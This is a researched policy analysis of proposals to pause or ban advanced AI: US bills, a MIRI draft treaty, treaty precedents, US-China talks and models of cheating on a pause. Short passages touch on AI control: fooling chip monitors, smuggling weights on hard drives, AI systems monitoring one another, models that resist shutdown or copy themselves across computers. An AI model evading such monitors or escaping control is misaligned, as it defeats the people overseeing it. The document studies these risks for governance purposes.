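The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, workers share in the economic gains, and new data centres don't raise household electricity bills or worsen climate change. Affected communities would gain a veto over construction. One of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. American companies couldn't export computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. This restriction is meant to keep construction from moving abroad as it did from Singapore.

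The enforcement provisions in Sanders's bill are limited. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to violators, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms of its own. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) lists no cosponsors.

The moratorium also would not stop the training of better models. Existing data centres could keep running, and a 20 MW data centre can power roughly 20,000 H100s. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the 16-chip rule in the MIRI treaty, those chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than six days. Better methods would make the same chips more productive each year. Progress would slow considerably if the ban on upgrades stopped owners from replacing old chips with faster ones, but a freeze on buildings would restrain the largest future runs far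 more than the runs companies can already do.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a more direct approach in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause development of other advanced models until a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate them. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

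The ban depends on a definition that its sponsors have already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar in early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet that description. When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, they described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new wording is narrower, but there is no agreed test for it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids, so a defendant facing prison would have good reason to challenge the definition.

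Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity would also count as superintelligence, even if they didn't surpass people at most tasks. This criterion covers the danger the sponsors care about most, but a regulator would have to infer that ability from narrower tests, such as those for hacking and biological weapons.

The temporary pause has a much clearer trigger. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the new department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above it. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training for a particular purpose), or deploy one that wasn't already on the market. People could keep using today's chatbots,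 but unless the final text makes an exception, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a released model couldn't retrain it to correct the fault.

After the pause, companies would need the department's permission both to develop advanced models and to release them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Existing law lacks these powers over training and internal use. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks or resist shutdown.

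People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as for wilful violations of export controls. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets and intellectual property, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". These penalties would deter a large developer much more than the states' fines do. But seizing a company that supplies hospitals and banks would be very disruptive, so the department might hesitate, and a developer might count on that.

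Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced its companion, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both are in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda in the new Congress.

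### Whether Congress would pass a limit

The elections made a federal limit more likely, but still not probable. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to support a limit even if every Democrat did. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If all members vote, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, which is 11 more senators than the Democrats counted.

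Trump would very probably use his veto. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models. In June he instead set up a voluntary process that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. His officials have taken the same position abroad. In September all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles that discourage creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Lutnick co-hosted the meeting, less than three months after ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The administration is evidently willing to restrict a particular model when it sees a security threat, but doesn't want a standing regulator that could slow the whole industry.

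Some less sweeping bills have Republican support. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme before release. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day a violation continues. The minimum would be $365 million a year, less than 1% of the total for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, so a determined developer could pay it and continue the violation unless courts imposed much more.

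Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The revised bill would override state laws only where they are weaker, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. Audits would give the government more information about what happens inside laboratories, but wouldn't by themselves let it stop anything. Amodei's proposal goes further than Trahan's bill because it would let regulators block the training of inadequately protected models. It is still much narrower than the Sanders ban, because a developer could resume training once it had suitable safeguards.

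The Fable order supports Fist and colleagues' argument for preparing before deciding whether to slow AI, because officials who had already settled on a testing standard could have told Anthropic what it had to fix. But preparation doesn't create legal authority, so even well-equipped inspectors would need a law that allowed them to stop a dangerous training run.

Public opinion gives politicians some reason to act. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll the following month, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate. Neither result shows majority support for a ban. People who are worried about jobs, electricity prices or fake videos may still not want to give up better medicine or let China take the lead to slow AI. Polls that included those trade-offs would better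 show how long support for a real limit would last.

Even if Congress overrode a veto, the president would still appoint the officials who enforced the limit. Under the Sanders bill, the pause ends when the department has its full staff and has made its safety rules. A president who opposed the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules. Courts could check that the rules met the law's requirements, but would struggle to make an unwilling secretary inspect data centres thoroughly.

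## What an international body could enforce

Even a strict national law leaves developers in other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft treaty would therefore create an international body with worldwide reach, but it would leave nearly all the power with the United States and China.

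### Who would decide

The member states would form a coalition with two bodies. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, and its members would fund the regular budget. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of registering chips, coordinating inspections and defining which research is forbidden. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's director-general for a four-year term and could dismiss them at any time.

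Both Council members must agree before the Council can take any new step, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that no AI treaty could work without both countries and that a small council can react quickly. They compare the Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But that board has 35 members, who decide by vote and have no veto.

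The technical body would police research as well as chips. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do research that the treaty forbids, and auditors would work inside organisations that once built frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They also cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called checking a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

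### One suspected violation, from report to response

Suppose an engineer learns that her government is secretly training a model on 10,000 undeclared H100s. Under the draft, she can report this to the technical body in confidence, and other member states have to offer her asylum or similar protection. But the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. If her government is one of the two, it will find out that somebody has talked. The draft protects informants' names, though this may not help much if only a few dozen people know about the site.

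Any member state can take up her report and demand an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't convincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Both Council members must approve the inspection. The accused state then has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The inspectors also need the accused state's approval, and it doesn't have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

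An accused government that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out of the building for at least six days. At the speed assumed for the 16-chip rule, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so it could finish five forbidden runs before inspectors enter. Somebody could also carry the finished model out on a hard drive.

If inspectors confirm a violation, the Council can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Under the draft, trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come before force. The last resort is "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

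| Step | Time allowed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain | The accused state can stall or lie |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of approval; no deadline for approval | The United States or China; the accused state can also reject inspectors |
| Penalties from the Council | No deadline | The United States or China |
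| UN sanctions | No deadline | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Protective action by one state | Immediate in an emergency | Nobody in advance; the Council reviews it afterwards |

The draft doesn't require an accused Council member to abstain, so if the hidden chips are in China, China can block the inspection and every collective penalty. The United States could do the same for a site on its own territory. The procedure works against a smaller state if both powers want it to, but a patron on the Council might protect that state too.

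Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but theirs would need approval to go ahead. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Adopting the convention's rule would remove the veto, though the two powers might then refuse to join. States also might not use the procedure. None requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even when governments openly accused each other of cheating.

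The draft allows protective actions so that members can respond even when the Council is deadlocked. A member with credible evidence may act without the Council's approval if the action is necessary and proportionate and the member publishes its aim and its conditions for stopping. The other members promise not to retaliate. However, a Council member that acted wrongly could veto any finding against itself.

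The legal basis for attacking a data centre is doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run is hard to describe as one. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, and a state that never joined the coalition hasn't agreed to tolerate an attack on its data centres. A strike on a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. In such a case, the body would probably help most by providing evidence that other governments could use to apply their own pressure.

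### What existing treaties can inspect and compel

| Regime | What outsiders can inspect | What can happen to an offender |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Declared nuclear sites, and suspected ones if the state lets inspectors in | Referral to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared chemical sites, and any site on challenge | Loss of rights under the treaty; referral to the UN |
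| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing routinely | A complaint to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Figures that states report | Loss of trade rights and financial help |
| MIRI draft | Data centres, chip plants and research organisations | Loss of chips, sanctions and possibly force |

The IAEA is the closest existing equivalent to the inspectorate an AI treaty would need. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) open their sites only if they choose to.

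The IAEA can't force its way into a site or punish anybody. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection that the agency had requested after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. Its board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which haven't made North Korea disarm.

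Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue against a similar treaty for AI. The number of nuclear states has grown from five to nine since the treaty took effect. The article also argues that America's promises to defend its allies did more than the treaty to persuade other countries not to build nuclear weapons.

The count is a little harsh, since most historians think Israel had built its first bombs by 1967, before the treaty existed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Defenders of the NPT also point out that governments once expected far more nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. Nobody can show how many countries would have the bomb without the NPT, because American security guarantees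 and international inspections operated at the same time. They probably reinforced each other, since a country can more safely do without a bomb if inspectors are checking its neighbours.

How encouraging the NPT is as a precedent depends on which AI risks one worries about. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence outside the treaty comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard four failures would be unacceptable. Someone who mainly worries about AI-assisted crime or terrorism could reasonably be satisfied with a treaty that slowed the spread of dangerous models.

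The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Members exchange information voluntarily and meet for a review every five years. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Biology is difficult to inspect because the equipment is small, common and mostly used for peaceful purposes. If better methods eventually allowed dangerous models to be trained on a few ordinary chips, an AI treaty would have the same problem.

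The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has no inspectors but has been more successful. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and enforced the phase-out through trade restrictions. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers. Poorer members got about ten extra years to comply and money to convert their factories, and every UN member eventually joined.

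MIRI proposes similar incentives for AI. Members would refuse AI services from countries outside the coalition and deny them chips, while offering countries that joined access to shared computing clusters. This threat would be more serious than the one against CFC users, because no outsider could quickly build a replacement for the chip supply chain. However, the AI industry is much larger. Scher compares CFC sales of about $10 billion a year with Nvidia's 2025 market value of $4 trillion. These measures aren't really comparable, and he guesses that the true ratio is nearer thirty to one. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, but an AI company has no substitute to offer a customer who wants a better model.

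Air samples can also reveal cheating on the Montreal Protocol, though they could not reveal a secret AI training run. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### Why software and private ownership matter

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, so if about eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, they know that somebody may have enough for a bomb. Somebody who steals an AI model takes a copy and leaves the original, so an inventory wouldn't show the theft. Some models are also already free to download, and Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have used one to attack Taiwanese government websites. An international body could prevent the training of more capable models, but it couldn't recall the ones that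 people have downloaded.

Unlike nuclear weapons, most frontier AI models and the data centres that run them belong to private companies, so a treaty would need national laws that oblige those companies to cooperate. The United States passed such a law in 1998 so that inspectors could enter chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Until Congress passed a similar law for AI, American companies might have no clear duty to obey a treaty the president had signed.

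Scher adds that governments already see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but not all of them see AI that way. An improvement that makes a model better at repairing software can also make it better at hacking. This makes it harder for negotiators to ban the weapon while promoting the peaceful use, as the NPT does with nuclear bombs and power stations.

### What the UN can do

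The UN Security Council can order every country to apply sanctions and can authorise force. In 2004 it required all states, including those that hadn't signed the relevant treaties, to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. In principle, it could also order all states to register their AI chips. But any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, and two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. The Council could therefore help these two countries restrain others but couldn't restrain either of them.

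No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel may warn of dangers, but it can't inspect a data centre. The Secretary-General can only persuade. Before the United States and China reached their September agreement, António Guterres urged them to discuss AI, as Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports. In November he called for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026).

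### Military exemptions

Treaties and laws often exempt armed forces. The IAEA's rules let a state remove nuclear material for submarine fuel from normal inspection, even if the uranium could be used in a bomb. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN's new panel and dialogue cover only civilian AI.

The MIRI draft is stricter because its training limits also apply to armed forces. But it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated instruments and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that military and intelligence agencies may otherwise refuse any monitoring, and acknowledge that other members might resent the special treatment.

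A military base is also the obvious place to hide a forbidden project, since it has guards, secrecy laws and often its own power supply. The privacy-preserving hardware that Harack and colleagues propose would help, but it isn't ready. If inspectors can't verify what a site's chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Few generals would accept that for computers that guide missiles or analyse intelligence. Any exception would have to cover too little computing power to train a frontier model, a limit that inspectors could check more easily than what each computer does.

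### States without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier developer, and the draft asks them to accept rules that two other countries control. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees, whereas under most treaties an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Members outside the Council can suggest changes and attend a review every three years, but they have no vote. The Council can admit new members, and countries that control part of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, could demand a seat in return for their cooperation.

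Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, but it could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Although it isn't a member of the NPT, it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The training limits are more equal than the NPT, which lets five members keep their nuclear weapons. They forbid even the United States and China to train larger models. But they also preserve the lead that American and Chinese companies have. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit. A country without such a model couldn't legally train one to catch up, and a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would restrict how far it could adapt someone else's model to its own language or needs.

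In return, under MIRI's draft, these countries would get technical help and computing power for approved uses, and richer members would share the costs of monitoring. Smaller countries may still hesitate, since searching for chips costs them more relative to their economies. For a country that already rents its AI from abroad, access to good models on secure terms would probably be worth more than the theoretical right to train its own. A country trying to build its own AI industry would lose much more, and the draft has no grace period like the Montreal Protocol's.

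### How far Washington and Beijing have got

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name for the talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the name in the Chinese text, "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

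Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. He expects an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country to be one trigger for notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

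Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI shouldn't conduct major military actions by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA.

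Even a written version would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to define a "major" military action and check that a person had really made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding also restricts only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply fully while training more capable models.

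As of early December, neither government has agreed to slow AI development. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But Trump added that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include the MIRI treaty. Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and the AI race, which he says the United States must keep winning.

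Scher and colleagues' plan would reach a treaty in stages, and the two governments have taken some of the early steps. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and the incident channel resembles one in the plan's second stage. Bessent also said before the Shenzhen meeting that the governments would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second stage would also have each country disclose where its large data centres are and notify the other before major training runs. Neither has promised to do so. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

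## Whether rival states would keep to a limit, and how it would end

The United States and China haven't agreed to slow AI, so a limit might have to begin in one country. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that if the United States slowed alone, China would slow too, because Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to following American ones. Many people expect instead that China would continue at its present speed and take the lead.

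### If the United States slowed alone

Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the American frontier, judging by release dates. The real gap may be about two months wider, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk estimates how far behind China would be without American help, starting from a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past experience. Chinese laboratories seem to recover half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Without any help from following the American laboratories, they might be 13–14 months behind.

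ChinaTalk compares following the leading AI companies to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A follower can train on the leader's model outputs (distillation), buy training data for far less a few months later, or steal secrets. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would be learning from material about six months older, and the gap might barely change. But delaying releases doesn't in itself slow the growth of AI capability.

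Cutting American computing power would shorten the companies' lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount to the 13-month lead, it adds 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would then lose only about a quarter of their lead.

The evidence for these figures is thin. The estimate for distillation relies on a few results, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the defences hold, Chinese progress will slow anyway, and an American slowdown would slow it only a little more. Coding may be an exception, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and a rival can check that code by running it.

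Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) doubts that China would choose to slow down now. It cites a Stanford comparison from March 2026 in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this doesn't contradict ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk argues that China would have less to copy, but Chinese laboratories would still have their own research. How long an American lead would last depends on how far that research could make up for having less to copy.

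### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower. In its simplest form, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to copy. From an initial gap G₀, it catches up after

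T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose that the follower is six months behind and that copying at first contributes 3.9 times as much to its progress as its own research. At its initial speed, it would close the gap in six months, but it needs about 12 because copying contributes less over time. In the full model, the follower's own research also accelerates as computing power grows and AI becomes more useful to researchers. Gan calibrates the model so that catching up still takes 12 months, which implies that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

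In this example, if the leader stopped alone for a year, it would keep its lead and the probability of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% in a race to 29%. Milder national rules can increase the risk. A monthly ceiling on the leader's own risk raises the global probability to 97%, because it slows the leader most when AI is nearly at its most capable. This gives the follower, whose safety research is weaker, time to reach the same dangerous level. All these probabilities depend on the assumption that unrestrained development by the leader would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

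### When cheating starts to pay

If both countries pause, each needs enough time to respond if the other secretly starts again. This response window is the time the cheat needs to catch up minus the time the other side needs to restart. The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because chips keep accumulating and a programme that starts later has more of them. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that restarting takes no time. Under these assumptions, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later.

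Gan then asks whether cheating would pay, and gives each outcome an invented value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time. Let m be the number of times a month that inspectors would, on average, discover a cheat. The chance that they discover one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and discovery leads back to a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

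3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring. But each country also has to pay for it, at an assumed cost of 27m, and won't pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a joint pause over a race. So m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, and the window must last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing together |
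|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could continue until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

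The standard of deterrence is also low, because a cheat at the threshold has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but few governments would trust their security to an agreement that a rival could break successfully 68% of the time. To reduce the rival's chance of success to 10%, mw would have to reach 2.3, which takes six times as much monitoring. Even on the first day this would cost 5.2, more than three times the gain, so a pause that met this standard would not be worthwhile for the two countries in the example.

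### What happens when the assumptions change

Gan says that the dates follow from the inputs he chose and are not forecasts, and that no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control. How much the follower relies on copying the leader is a more useful input to vary, because there is at least some evidence about it. In the table below, the follower always starts six months behind and keeps pace with the leader before the pause, so the less it copies, the more of its progress comes from its own research.

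| Follower's initial progress from copying | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | Never |

ChinaTalk's estimate that following cuts China's lag in half doesn't translate exactly into a share of monthly progress. But if copying supplied about half of that progress, cooperation in this example would end between the third and the eighth month. Blocking copying, by contrast, slows the follower's catch-up if the follower can't make up for the loss. When Gan halves the rate of copying without changing the follower's own research, catching up takes 14.9 months instead of 12.

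Retaliation is also a problem because the agreement depends on a threat to restart a race that both sides consider dangerous. If they believe a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart it, so its threat isn't credible. In Gan's example, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. Governments that most fear a race may therefore find it hardest to deter cheating.

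A successful breach might also matter less than the example assumes. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays frozen for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it but still loses the race afterwards, because the follower's research is much slower than the leader's. The temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before losing it, for example to win a military confrontation.

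### Plan A and its five-year pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. *AI 2040* recommends this course of action, called Plan A, but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. From the early 2030s they allow companies to build more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would.

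During the five-year pause, people would keep using the expert-level systems, and enormous numbers of copies would work on alignment inside data centres. In case these systems were untrustworthy, guards would search everyone entering or leaving, outside connections would be too slow to smuggle out a model, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each system. Once people were confident that they had solved alignment, they would give AI systems the final say over a few critical powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders, elected or not, kept control of ordinary policy.

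*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, gives three reasons the scenario's creators don't want a much longer pause. First, arms control agreements tend to break down. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, training becomes cheaper, until so many people own enough computing power that they can't all be monitored. Third, a longer pause could give a cheating country time to get ahead. The project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and it calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

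Cooperation lasts 18.9 months in Gan's main example, less than a third of a five-year pause. Verified safety research on equal terms would make a pause more valuable to both sides, but it would extend cooperation only to month 25.5. However, the cheating country in Gan's example is much better equipped than the one in Plan A. Its secret research keeps growing with its total computing power and only has to pass the frozen frontier, whereas the cheat in Plan A has a small, fixed stock of hidden chips and has to win outright. If inspectors controlled every new chip, the response window would shrink much more slowly than Gan assumes.

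Plan A therefore depends heavily on the 98.5% figure. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million chips are untraced, which is about 5% of the world's stock and more than three times what Plan A allows for. Governments could probably trace many of those chips, but none has yet tried. Gan's model also isn't an independent test of the plan, because he took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind Plan A.

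The scenario also assumes that China would agree. America's leaders in it are unusually wise, but its rivals are meant to behave realistically. Its creators think China would accept because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be better than a loss. That reasoning is weaker if Chinese leaders believe they are about to catch up.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter warned that somebody could publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries. A defender of the plan replied that it already tries to slow the development of better methods, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't keep the discovery from the American and Chinese governments, which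 could each then run the new system without the other knowing. Another proposal was to restrict the supply of chips much more severely, which its advocate thought could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Both Plan A and Gan's model assume that governments will still be able to restrain AI when they decide to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways they could lose that ability and judges how easily they could recover from each.

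He considers four of them reversible, and three of those are mainly political. States may refuse to let rivals inspect them, AI companies may gain too much influence over policy, or nobody may be willing to punish a violation. A new government or a serious accident could change all three. The fourth is technical. Somebody may find a way to fool the instruments that monitor chips, but engineers can improve the instruments, and inspectors can insist on switching the chips off in the meantime.

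Another six would be difficult to reverse. Chips may spread to so many owners that governments lose track of them, or many more countries may learn to make them. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small, distant clusters, so that no single site looks suspicious. Internet providers could watch for the unusual traffic this causes, though a competent developer might disguise it. Restrictions on research could fail, and the world could divide into more than two powerful blocs, which would leave more governments to persuade. People may also come to depend on AI so much that they oppose restraint, which is one reason Barnett wants any limit to leave existing systems available.

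The last five are almost impossible to reverse, because they involve knowledge or software. Nobody can make researchers forget an efficient training method or an entirely new approach. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states can't verify that the developer has deleted every copy. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. A model is even harder to control once it has been released. If it could copy itself between computers, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

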